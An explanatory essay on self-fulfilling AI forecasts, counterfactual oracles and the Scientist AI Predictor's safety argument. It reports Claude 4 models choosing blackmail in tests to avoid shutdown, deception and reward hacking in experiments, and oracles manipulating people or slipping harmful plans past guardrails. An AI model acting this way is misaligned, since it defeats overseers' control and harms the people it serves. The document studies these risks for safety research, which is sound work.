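| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI-related documents removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

What people write about AI seems to affect these predictions, since removing it lowered the share of bad choices on both sets of questions. But the filter removed most discussion of AI, so the result does not show that frightening stories were responsible. Adding more such stories had only a small effect on the matching questions and none on the others. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, which lasted after all the models had received the same further training. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples then made bad choices 9 percent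 of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary web text.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging test from March 2026. Its researchers trained a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 230,000 of the good or bad documents, then trained it to reason but gave it no safety training. On the questions by Tice and colleagues, the documents had the expected effects, but smaller ones. In more realistic conversations and in tasks where the model acted as an agent, models trained on the good and bad documents did not differ consistently. In some tests, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs behaved better. The effect may therefore be limited to situations that closely resemble the documents.

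Anthropic found signs of a wider effect when it investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in tests, for example to stop engineers from shutting them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that the safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and did not prepare the models for situations where they could take actions. The models then treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as the AI in such a story would. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

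In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The stories were not about blackmail, so the model did not improve just by memorising the right answer. But the improvement does not prove that stories about badly behaved AIs caused the blackmail.

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that training after the initial text prediction matters much more than stories about misaligned AI. The group writes scenarios about dangerous AI, so it has a stake in the question. It points out that the effects found by Hu and colleagues shrank after further training, and that one more story is a tiny part of a model's training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes the risk more seriously and suggests filtering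 out predictions of AI doom, but warns that this might make models less capable, especially at helping with alignment research.

Training on documents can also change what a model says about itself without changing how it behaves. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on documents claiming that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour, to try to stop it from misbehaving in other ways once it learned to reward hack. The model defended the claim under questioning and in debate, but learning to reward hack still made it misbehave more widely. A prompt during training that presented reward hacking as acceptable did prevent this.

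### What deception by chat models can show

Current chat models are not pure predictors. After training them to predict text, developers train them by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. When such a model deceives someone, it may do so because similar outputs earned high rewards, so its deceptions are weak evidence about systems that only predict. This training might also lead a model to seek reward for its own sake. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this tendency by changing what models believe.

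Models that have only learned to predict text, such as those Tice and colleagues tested before any further training, are better evidence. But their results can also be read in two ways. A model that picks the deceptive action 45 percent of the time may be reasonably predicting what an AI would do in the kind of text it learned from. If a developer then lets that model send emails based on its predictions, the recipients will be dealing with the character it predicts.

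## A start-up forecast with several answers that would come true

A predictor that has no preference about outcomes and imitates nobody may still have more than one correct answer to give. Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks an AI how likely her start-up is to succeed. The chance is 40 percent if she hears nothing, but any number she hears may change how she runs the company. A low number might lead her to invest less time and money, and a high one might lead her to invest more.

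If she hears a single probability p, Heitzig's invented reaction function makes the true chance

g(p) = p − (25/36) × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1)

| What she hears | Her true chance afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 60% | 54% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 85% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 90% |

Forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 percent would each come true. If the system kept correcting its forecast for her reaction, it would end up at 10 percent if it started just below 80, and at 90 percent if it started just above.

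### Choosing among accurate answers

Whichever of the three numbers the system announces, its output matches its estimate, and the founder ends up with a true belief about her chance. But the announcement determines whether that chance is one in ten or nine in ten. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, write that an oracle in this position is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it". Neither the founder's question about what would happen to her company nor the facts about the company settle which number she should hear.

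The most hopeful number may not be the best one for her. A forecast of 90 percent could lead her to put her savings into a company that still has a one in ten chance of failing, while a forecast of 10 percent could lead her to take a job she would enjoy more. To choose well, the system would need to know what is good for her. Hudson and Treutlein point out that this brings back the problem of giving an AI the right values, which people hoped to avoid by building a system that only answers questions. They mention real forecasting markets on whether a particular person will find a romantic partner. A high probability makes the person look desirable and a low one makes them seem to have a hidden flaw, so either could influence people who might get in touch.

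Accuracy doesn't determine which forecast the system gives, because forecasts of 10 and 90 percent earn the same quadratic score, as in the bank example. Repeated retraining doesn't compare the forecasts, so an accident of early training could decide the founder's prospects. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a prediction market also ends up close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight in it, but something must still determine which one.

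Another option is to choose the forecast by a rule that ignores its consequences. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) suggests picking the prediction that "commits the least about the future". If that means the least certain forecast, the founder would hear 80 percent. This would double her chance of success compared with saying nothing, even though the rule doesn't take her success into account. The Scientist AI design, covered in the next section, leaves such choices to a separate program with written criteria that people can audit (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*).

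An accurate forecast can also be far from what would have happened without one. *Predicting perverse donors* describes a donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000 but asks the recipient to predict the gift before handing it over. The donor then gives £1 less than predicted, with a minimum of zero, regardless of the amount on the original cheque. The only accurate prediction is therefore £0. If the donor instead gives £1 more than predicted, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000.

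Few people behave like this donor, and according to the post, most self-fulfilling predictions concern situations that were already finely balanced. The exception is a prediction that suggests a new course of action. Suppose the owner of a company that makes £100,000 a year in profit asks an AI to predict next year's profit. If the AI predicts zero, the owner may assume a hidden disaster and close the company. If it predicts £10 million, the owner may look for the one project that could earn that much and put everything into it.

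A reader of the post objected that a predictor trained on past data would never discover such answers. The reply was that it could discover them gradually, because people react a little even to ordinary forecasts. This would only happen if developers kept training the predictor on outcomes its forecasts had influenced.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle avoids the choice by predicting what would happen if nobody read the answer. As a worst case, they assume the system is arbitrarily intelligent, wants as much reward as possible, and knows an answer that would persuade people to release it from its restrictions.

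The procedure for the founder's question would be as follows:

1. The oracle writes its answer without knowing whether anyone will read it.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call hiding it an "erasure", and it happens only rarely.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down. Only then does the founder read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits to see whether the company succeeds, then rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.

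In symbols, the reward is

R = I × S(outcome, answer)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is the score. An answer that people read can change the outcome, but it earns nothing. An answer that nobody reads can earn points, but it can't change the outcome. The usual guarantee for proper scoring rules therefore applies, and the oracle does best by reporting the true chance of success given an erasure, which is 40 percent.

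Suppose the device hides one answer in a hundred. The answer "90 percent" would come true in the other 99 cases, but the oracle gets no credit for them. When the answer is hidden, the true chance is 40 percent, so "90 percent" earns only 0.02 points on average under the quadratic rule. Answering "10 percent" would earn 0.34, and "40 percent" would earn 0.52. Persuading the founder to do something for the oracle would earn nothing, because the oracle has already received its final reward when she reads the answer.

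The argument assumes that the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic scoring system and that it optimises only for the reward for the current question. The question must also be precise enough for a machine to check, for example whether the company will still be trading in three years. Some questions need an experiment as well. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors try it after an erasure.

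The procedure is also slow and needs many questions. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, developers need 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples, and if the questions are about start-ups, developers would have to wait years for each result.

### An answer about a world she is not in

Once the founder has read "40 percent", her true chance is 31 percent. Under the heading "Your chance of success", the answer gives her a false belief, even though the oracle reported its estimate faithfully and nobody chose the number for its effect. As with the election forecaster's 55 percent, a more careful heading would make the answer honest but would not tell her what her chance is now.

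If she knew how she reacts to forecasts, she could try to correct the answer herself and work out that her chance had fallen to 31 percent. But if believing this affects her as much as hearing it from the oracle, her chance drops to 23 percent, then 17, and eventually settles at 10. The oracle would then have started her toward the worst of the three fixed points, even though it had no influence on its own score.

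Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same kind of gap in an experiment. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company made a fixed profit if nobody saw the forecast, and 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the forecast if people saw it. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. For a company that would make 6 if the forecast stayed hidden, the network predicted 6, and the company made 7.8 when the forecast was published. The forecast that would have come true was 10.5.

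This is less of a problem for warnings. People who ask an oracle about future dangers want to know what will happen if they do nothing, so that they can prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that such predictions should be self-negating, and proposes an oracle in which erasures happen only in the system's planning model. Nobody then has to hide real answers, but the system must accurately model a situation that never occurs.

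Erasure can also fail to isolate the oracle from the outcome. A founder who receives no answer will probably ask again, perhaps in different words. If she reads the second answer, it may affect her company and therefore the first answer's score. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. Hudson and Treutlein doubt that people would follow such a rule when they badly want to know. Different companies' oracles could cause the same problem, as in the semiconductor example, because hiding one oracle's answer leaves the others visible. The companies could solve this by agreeing to hide their answers to the same questions at the same time, but competitors might not cooperate.

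Changing the imaginary world creates other difficulties. If the oracle did not exist, people would have a reason to build one and ask it the same question. Hudson and Treutlein suggest imagining instead that a simpler oracle with fixed answers has replaced it. If the simple oracle always told founders like this one "40 percent", the real oracle would predict 31 percent. This avoids the search for a fixed point, but reading the answer would again make it wrong, because her chance would then be 23 percent.

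A capable oracle might also infer that people read most of its answers. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument this makes no difference, because a system that optimises only for reward would ignore the cases that earn none. But training on erased cases does not guarantee that a system will optimise only for that reward. It might learn to predict what will happen, which earns the same score as long as the answer stays hidden. When people do read the answer, such a system would have to account for their reaction, and it would again have three numbers to choose from.

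Erasure is still better protection than training on historical records. The oracle cannot tell which of its answers will be among the rare ones that count, so it is trained to ignore its influence in situations where it usually has some. A predictor trained only on the past gets no such training. But developers would struggle to confirm which habit the oracle had learned, because they can check its answers only against outcomes, and the outcomes after an erasure are consistent with both habits.

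### An answer made of several numbers

Heitzig objects to letting an oracle choose among several correct answers, because it could learn to use that choice to influence events. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a set of probabilities determined by a rule that its designers fix in advance. The oracle would still influence people, but Heitzig does not object to that, since they consult it in order to act on what they learn.

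The founder's reaction now depends on the whole set. Heitzig assumes that ambiguity unsettles her, so that a wider range pulls her chance closer to the 40 percent she would have had without a forecast:

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4

Here C is the set of numbers she hears, m is the midpoint between the lowest and highest, and w is the distance between them. If C contains one number, w is zero and the formula gives the same result as before. If C is empty, she hears nothing and f is 0.4.

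The least one could ask is that the true chance lies in the set after she has heard it. Many sets pass this test, including the useless range from 0 to 100 percent. Heitzig requires more, and calls the stronger condition strong self-consistency. Take any selection of numbers from the set, including all of them or none, and suppose the founder hears only that selection. Her true chance must then be a number in the set. Every number in the set must also be the result of some such selection. In symbols,

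C = F(C), where F(C) = { f(S) : S ⊆ C }

The condition therefore also covers a founder who considers only part of the report. Several sets may satisfy the condition, so Heitzig's rule is to report the smallest, which mathematicians call the least fixed point of F.

A smallest set always exists, by a theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski. The proof relies only on the fact that adding numbers to C never removes any from F(C), which holds because every earlier selection is still available.

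A set C is "closed off" if it contains the result of every selection from it, so that F(C) ⊆ C. The full range from 0 to 1 is closed off, so there is at least one such set. Let L be the set of numbers that all closed-off sets have in common. Any selection from L is also a selection from each closed-off set, so its result is in all of them and therefore in L. Hence F(L) ⊆ L. Applying F to both sides gives F(F(L)) ⊆ F(L), so F(L) is also closed off and must contain L. Therefore F(L) = L. Every other strongly self-consistent set is closed off, so it contains L, which makes L the smallest.

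The proof that a single correct public forecast exists requires people to react smoothly, but this one does not. The smallest set is never empty, because it always contains the founder's chance if she hears nothing. If her chance did not depend on what she heard, the set would contain only that number, like an ordinary forecast.

### What the founder would hear

The system can find the set by starting with an empty one and adding results in rounds. With no forecast, the chance is 40 percent, so 40 goes into the set. A forecast of "40 percent" makes the chance 31 percent. A forecast of "31 percent" makes it 23, and "31 or 40 percent" makes it 27. After three rounds the set contains 23, 27, 31 and 40, and the next round adds values as low as 17.

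The numbers approach 10 percent but never reach it, so Heitzig works with sets that include such limits. The final set contains every value from 10 to about 26 percent, plus isolated points above that, including 27, 31 and 40 percent. It excludes 35 percent, for example, because no selection from the set produces that chance.

This is an awkward thing to tell anyone, and it leaves out 80 and 90 percent, although both would come true if the system announced them. They are left out because the process starts at 40, below the tipping point at 80, and none of the selections leads above 40.

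Heitzig offers an "even-handed" alternative, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that includes 40 percent and all the single numbers that would come true. In the example, this set is the range from 10 to 90 percent.

A simpler approach is to allow only unbroken ranges. The smallest suitable range then often runs from the baseline, meaning the chance if she hears nothing, to the fixed point that someone would reach by starting there and repeatedly correcting the forecast. For the founder, it runs from 10 to 40 percent. Heitzig proves this result under two conditions:

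- The true chance changes continuously with a single announced number, and never falls when that number rises.
- Hearing a range never makes the chance higher or lower than hearing some single number from the range could make it.

The founder meets the first condition but sometimes breaks the second. Hearing "95 to 100 percent" would make her chance 92.7 percent, while hearing any single number in that range would make it at least 93.3 percent. The calculation that starts from 40 doesn't use ranges that high, and working through it directly still gives 10 to 40 percent.

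The range should run from the baseline to the stable fixed point that repeated corrections lead to, which may not be the nearest one. A fixed point is stable if small corrections lead back to it. If the founder's baseline were 60 percent, the nearest stable fixed point would be 90. But hearing "60 percent" would reduce her chance to 54, and further corrections would lead down to 10, so the correct range would be 10 to 60.

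Near a tipping point, a small error in estimating the baseline, which is what would happen if the founder heard nothing, could also completely change the report. With a baseline of 79 percent she would hear "10 to 79 percent", and with a baseline of 81 percent she would hear "81 to 90 percent".

The system also has to predict how she would react to many reports she will never hear. Heitzig's design has one network that estimates her chance after each possible report, and a separate search that applies the rule. Developers train the network only for accuracy and do not adjust it based on which report the search selects. But each founder hears only one report, so her outcome gives no direct evidence of how she would have reacted to the others. Heitzig leaves open how to learn those reactions. Fornasiere and colleagues, who would train their system on similar questions about what would happen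 if it gave a particular answer, also call this an open problem.

### Whether a range can mislead

Each of these ranges shows which chances different reports could produce, not how unsure the system is. The founder could easily take "10 to 90 percent" to mean that the system can predict almost nothing, or that her chance is about 50 percent, when the system has calculated that her chance will be 41 percent once she hears that range. People who confused a candidate's chance of winning with a share of the vote would probably find the distinction between possible chances and uncertainty even harder.

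"10 to 40 percent" is easier to use but leaves out more. A founder who hears it may wrongly conclude that nothing the system could have told her would have raised her chance above 40 percent. Heitzig defends the omission by arguing that someone who starts from the baseline and honestly corrects the forecast will never reach the higher fixed points. That is a good reason to leave them out of a forecast, but the founder may also want to know that if she had been confident, her confidence would have been justified.

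The range she hears also affects her chance. By Heitzig's formula, it is 22 percent after "10 to 40 percent", 41 percent after "10 to 90 percent", and 40 percent if she hears nothing. Both reports are correct because each range contains the resulting chance, but her chance after the first is about half her chance after the second. Under the rule, the people who decide which rule to use make the choice instead of the predictor.

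This is still an improvement, because a designer who fixes one rule for every question can't adjust it to steer a particular founder. Other people can inspect the rule and predict its results. But selection for effect could return if a company tried both rules on its customers and kept the one that brought in more business, as the clinic owner did with the waiting-time models.

Ranges may also be too wide to help. If the recipient asked about the donor who gives £1 less than predicted, Heitzig's method would give a range from zero to £1,000,000. Unlike the single accurate prediction, this range is connected to the original cheque, but it is little use for planning a budget.

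*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) proves a limit for a related kind of forecast, which gives a set of possible outcomes, such as a range of sales figures, with a guarantee that the real outcome will usually fall inside it. The limit depends on sensitivity, which is the size of people's reaction relative to the change in the forecast. Useful sets are possible if the sensitivity is below 1, but they need more data. A sensitivity of 0.5 multiplies the amount by roughly 4, and a sensitivity of 0.9 by roughly 100. At a sensitivity of 1 or more, no procedure can guarantee sets that contain the outcome as often as stated and also rule out enough possibilities to be useful.

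The founder's sensitivity is about 1.17 near 80 percent, so it exceeds that limit for part of the range. The result does not apply directly to Heitzig's sets, which contain probabilities and are defined for a system that already has an accurate model of how she reacts. But it suggests that strong reactions partly cause wide answers, and that a better rule for choosing the set would not always narrow them.

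The system could prevent some of the misunderstandings by explaining that 40 percent was her chance before she asked, that repeated corrections would lead to 10 percent, and that 80 and 90 percent would also have come true if it had announced them. But she would also react to the explanation, and the system would have to estimate that reaction before it could tell whether its range was still correct.

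## The Scientist AI Predictor, designed to have no stake in outcomes

The Scientist AI is a proposed system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true without having goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, leads the research at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal. He and twelve co-authors proposed the design in 2025, and a year later he and colleagues published a mathematical argument for its safety. The proposal is the most fully developed case for a predictor that can model people, including their reactions to its own forecasts, without trying to influence them.

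The design has three main parts. One program turns documents into a dataset. A neural network, called the Predictor, estimates probabilities. An outer program asks the Predictor questions and decides which answers people see. Anything that involves pursuing a goal, such as avoiding harm or searching for information, belongs in the outer program, where people can read and audit the rules.

Fornasiere and colleagues explain this division by treating agency as a combination of intelligence, the ability to act, and a preference for some outcomes over others. They want to keep the intelligence and limit the other two. By their definition, even a simple classifier has a preference if its designers give one class double weight.

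### Recording who said what

An ordinary language model repeats popular myths because people often write them. The Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, but a program would first rewrite each sentence as a true statement. "The Earth is flat" would become "this website stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which is true regardless of the Earth's shape. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, so it would become a record that a certain person said it. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements would count as facts.

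The Predictor then has to explain why people made these claims. Each explanation must include a statement about whether the claim is true, and the Predictor must give that statement a probability, although the data usually can't confirm or refute it. A companion model, the Explainer, suggests other statements that might help, for example that the website's authors belong to a group that shares the belief.

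Training pushes the Predictor's answers towards a Bayesian posterior. To calculate one exactly, a system would give each possible account of the world a prior probability, higher for simpler accounts, and then give more weight to the accounts that made the observed data likely.

Suppose the prior probability that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis is 50 percent. If it does, 80 percent of web writers would say it does, and if it doesn't, 70 percent would still say it does because the myth is popular. Reading one such claim raises the probability only to 53 percent. If the data also include measurements that are ten times as likely if cracking is harmless, the probability falls to 10 percent. But the Predictor would still assign a 71 percent probability to the next web writer making the same claim. It can therefore predict what people will say about knuckle cracking without giving their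 claim as its own answer to whether cracking causes arthritis.

It is harder to ensure that "cracking causes arthritis" has the same meaning in the Predictor as it does for readers. In the network, it might instead stand for "experts say that cracking causes arthritis", which would also explain much of what people write. Bengio and colleagues reply that a fact can explain measurements, translations and conflicting claims together, so a statement with the wrong meaning would fit the data less well. This is plausible in medicine, where there are many measurements. It is less convincing for history or people's motives, where most of the evidence is claims and little of it can distinguish the truth from accepted opinion. Bengio and colleagues treat the intended meaning as an assumption that researchers still need to test.

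The Scientist AI proposal also has no finished method for sorting claims from facts, only a list of requirements for one. Mistakes could be serious because the Predictor would treat a false claim as certain if the sorting program had recorded it as a fact. The proposed safeguards are to check the data for suspicious records and to have the system decline to answer more often when such errors are possible.

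### Training that ignores consequences

In consequence-invariant training, no training signal depends on the effects of a model's deployed predictions. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and its training error is zero only if every answer matches the posterior. As with a language model trained on fixed documents, a false prediction cannot improve the score by changing the data. Developers also may not choose between trained versions by how accurate their forecasts were after people had read them. Under these rules, training would never have rewarded the bank-run forecaster for announcing certainty, because its score would not have depended on the depositors' reaction.

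In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio contrasted this with earlier ideas for oracles. He said a system rewarded for its future accuracy might lie now to get more computing power or to make the world easier to predict.

The Predictor may still learn about the effects of forecasts, including its own. If a newspaper publishes one of its forecasts and the bank then fails, developers can add both events to the data for a later training run. But the rule must restrict people as well as code. A company that trained ten Predictors and kept the one with the most satisfied customers would break the rule, even if each training run had followed it.

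Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. Suppose someone relabels future events without changing the past or any prior probability, for example by swapping heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats each Predictor the same as its relabelled counterpart. Training that rewarded Predictors for making heads come up would not be consequence-invariant, because it would favour a Predictor over its counterpart.

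They illustrate what the symmetry can prevent with a number that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of an upward move equals whatever chance the Predictor announces, as long as that is between 25 and 75 percent. A Predictor could therefore steer the number towards 10 while making only accurate forecasts, by announcing 75 percent whenever the number is below 10 and 25 percent whenever it is above.

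A Predictor with the required symmetry could not do this. If it gave a 75 percent chance of moving up from 5, it would have to give a 75 percent chance of moving down from −5. But it could still steer the number towards zero, because that behaviour stays the same when positive and negative are swapped. The symmetry rules out only some goals. Symmetry is also a requirement for training, so a Predictor with lopsided errors could still lack it.

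In the first version of their paper, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the Predictor "has no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions. Two weeks later, they changed this to "is given no stake". The second wording is more accurate, because the rule controls what developers reward, and a network could still acquire a preference by accident.

### Asking what each announcement would do

If a forecast affects its own outcome, several answers may be correct. For the founder in the previous section, announcements of 10, 80 and 90 percent would each come true. The design avoids this problem by treating an announced prediction as an intervention, an action that sets the announcement to a chosen value. The outer program picks a number and queries the Predictor about what would happen if the system announced it. For an announcement of 40 percent to the founder, an accurate answer would be 31 percent.

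Each question has one correct answer given the data, so the Predictor has no choice to make. The outer program then picks one of the three announcements that would come true, using a written rule that people can audit. That rule might select the one with the least predicted harm. Heitzig's rule for reporting a set of numbers would also take the choice away from the predictor.

A critic of the 2025 design objected that if a predictor ignores the effect of its own words, it can only describe a world it isn't in. Treating announcements as interventions answers this objection, because the Predictor then accounts for their effects. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Bengio acknowledged the opposite danger. He gave the example of an AI so trusted that whichever candidate it names will win an election. If the AI chose the name itself, he said, it would be "starting to have agency through its prediction".

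To answer these questions, the Predictor must predict how people would react to announcements it has never made. Bengio and colleagues require it to use the same causal laws for the future as for the past, so it could learn from reactions to other people's forecasts. They also suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. Neither method guarantees accurate answers about a trusted AI's first forecast of a bank run.

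Sometimes no prediction would come true once announced, so the outer program may release the number that comes closest. In Hudson's intensive care example, that number is 70 percent, which also had the highest expected score. Announcing it denies patients care that would save most of them. The Predictor is honest here, but the outer program gives doctors a number that differs from the Predictor's estimate of 90 percent.

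### When the system stays silent

The outer program also includes a guardrail, which uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm would be if the system released an answer and if it withheld it. The guardrail compares the two probabilities using log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. A probability of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, 90 percent has 2.2, and 10 percent has −2.2. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by a set threshold or more, the system withholds it.

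Suppose a bank has a 10 percent chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing. Printing a forecast of 90 percent would raise the chance to 90 percent, an increase of 4.4 in log-odds. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block that forecast. It would allow a forecast of 10 percent, which would also be accurate once printed.

The guardrail selects outputs for their effect on people, but it does so openly and under a rule that people have written. Honest answers can still mislead readers who see only some of them. If the newspaper publishes forecasts for 95 sound banks and the guardrail withholds those for five weak ones, readers who don't know about the missing forecasts will think banks are safer than they are. Those who do know may take the silence as a warning and withdraw their money. Bengio and colleagues assume that saying nothing is the cautious option, and note that cases where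 silence is risky need separate analysis.

### How rare a dangerous Predictor would be

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a Predictor that consistently understated a danger could get harmful answers past it. The safety argument is meant to show that training is very unlikely to produce such a Predictor. It uses these definitions:

- A Predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers, with the guardrail in place, raises the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that always stays silent. The posterior supplies the probabilities for this test.
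- A loss band is a group of Predictors with about the same training error.
- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band when networks have random initial settings.
- C_bad is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

The result is

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Before training, the dangerous share of each band is at most R_shell. Training multiplies that share by at most C_bad, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell in every band. The overall probability is an average across the bands, so it has the same upper bound. This bound holds at every step of training.

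If one in a billion random Predictors in the worst band is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the upper limit would be 1, which would not exclude any probability.

Bengio and colleagues prove this inequality and show that the exact posterior has the symmetry described above. They assume that a finite C_bad exists, and argue informally that both numbers are small. Consequence-invariant training makes a small C_bad plausible, though the proof does not use it, because training that never measures the effects of predictions should not directly favour dangerous Predictors.

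The case for a small R_shell rests on the number of errors needed to cause harm. In one example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to the health of 100 users. This might require the Predictor to misjudge 100 critical replies to each user as safe, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1 percent of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

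The paper calls this number illustrative, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. But a neural network's errors are often far from independent, because the network applies what it has learned in one case to similar ones. A Predictor that underestimated the harm of flattery might misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If 1 percent of Predictors had this fault, R_shell could be close to 1 percent. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a plan step by step, but a fault in the network can still produce the same error every time.

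An appendix makes the argument geometrically. Suppose Predictors can depart from the posterior in 1,000 independent directions, ten of which matter for a particular harm. If no direction is favoured, those ten contain on average 1 percent of a Predictor's total squared error. If a Predictor is dangerous only when they contain at least 10 percent, the probability that it is dangerous is below 10⁻³¹. But the paper acknowledges that the probability could be far higher if networks tend to make errors in those ten directions.

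Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system would be protected against anything a network with random settings could achieve only by extraordinary luck. The theorem requires dangerous Predictors to be rare not only among random networks in general but also among the very few that predict well, because trained Predictors have similarly low loss. These networks are too rare to study by generating random ones until some forecast accurately.

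The concern with C_bad is that training might favour dangerous Predictors by accident. One proposed test is to compare Predictors with similar training error and check whether anything that influences training, such as the size of the updates, also predicts which ones are dangerous. If it does, C_bad may be large. Another is to search for dangerous Predictors within a narrow loss band. Finding many would disprove a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

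Readers who doubt these assumptions can rely on a simpler result, which doesn't require a small C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the system is then safe if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail. This result doesn't guarantee safety during training or if the Predictor remains far from the posterior.

### When one forecast is enough

The argument for a small R_shell covers harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones. A self-fulfilling forecast may do harm without any error, so the rarity of dangerous errors doesn't protect against it. If the newspaper prints a 90 percent chance that the bank will fail, the forecast matches the Predictor's estimate and the posterior, readers believe something true, and the bank will probably fail.

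The outer program has to provide the protection. It can compare the effects of announcing 10 and 90 percent, but it will do so only if its designers have listed a bank run as a harm. If they listed only the loss of human control over AI, an outer program that chose by accuracy alone could announce 90 percent.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary of the safety argument, concludes that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That may be true of dangers that depend on inaccurate answers, but in the bank example a perfectly accurate forecast causes the harm.

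A single mistake by the guardrail could also be enough to cause harm. Suppose 1 percent of Predictors wrongly estimate that a forecast of 90 percent would not change the chance of a run. The table compares this case with harms that require more errors, assuming that errors are independent, as in the chatbot example.

| Errors needed | Share of Predictors that make them all | Limit on the probability if C_bad is 50 |
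|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹⁹⁹⁹ |

The theorem still applies to the single error, but a limit of 50 percent is too high to be reassuring. Bengio and colleagues exclude isolated honest mistakes and deliberate misuse from their safety claim. A harmful forecast published by mistake would usually count as an isolated honest mistake, even if it caused a bank to fail.

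Small risks can also add up. Suppose each released answer raises the log-odds of some harm by 0.01, well below the guardrail's threshold, and these increases add together. After 1,000 answers, a harm that started at one in a million would have a probability of about 2 percent. The authors therefore require a limit on the total risk from all answers, and suggest giving the system a risk budget that each answer draws on. They leave open how to show that a limit on each answer keeps the total within the budget.

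The posterior can also be wrong. If the data contain no sign that a certain rumour causes bank runs, a Predictor that matches the posterior will miss the danger. That Predictor does not count as dangerous under the theorem, which measures danger by what can be predicted from the posterior.

### What the Predictor knows but may not report

In alignment research, "eliciting latent knowledge" means getting a model to report what it internally treats as true instead of what a person would say. The Scientist AI partly addresses this problem because its explanations consist of statements in ordinary language, and the Predictor's final estimate depends on the probabilities it gives those statements. If the Predictor gave a false probability for "the bank is short of cash", its predictions about the bank would usually get worse, and training would penalise it.

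A network may also contain knowledge that it never expresses in words. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about an earlier version of the design, Bengio argued that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. The difference between withholding and lying is less reassuring when the Predictor acts as a guardrail. If part of the network represents a danger but the stated risk is low, the outer program will release the answer just as if the Predictor had lied.

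Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden process aimed at causing harm would have to produce a consistent pattern of false safety estimates, which training penalises and the bound is meant to make rare. But the penalty might be tiny if the false estimates concerned only a few thousand unusual questions among billions. The reply then depends mostly on R_shell and C_bad being small, so uncertainty about hidden knowledge makes it more important to measure them.

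### Outside criticism

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a safe predictor could still give unsafe advice. If asked how to cure cancer, it might describe a plan that includes building an AI agent to do the work. The guardrail could block the plan, but this would again depend on the Predictor recognising the danger and on the designers having specified that kind of harm. The safety argument also does not cover an agent that someone else builds.

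A user could also turn the Predictor into an agent by asking it which of many actions is most likely to achieve a goal, then carrying out the best one. Bengio plans to build agents in roughly this way, with the guardrail checking each action. But a search for effective actions may also find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000, a program that tries 10,000 harmful plans will find about ten that get through.

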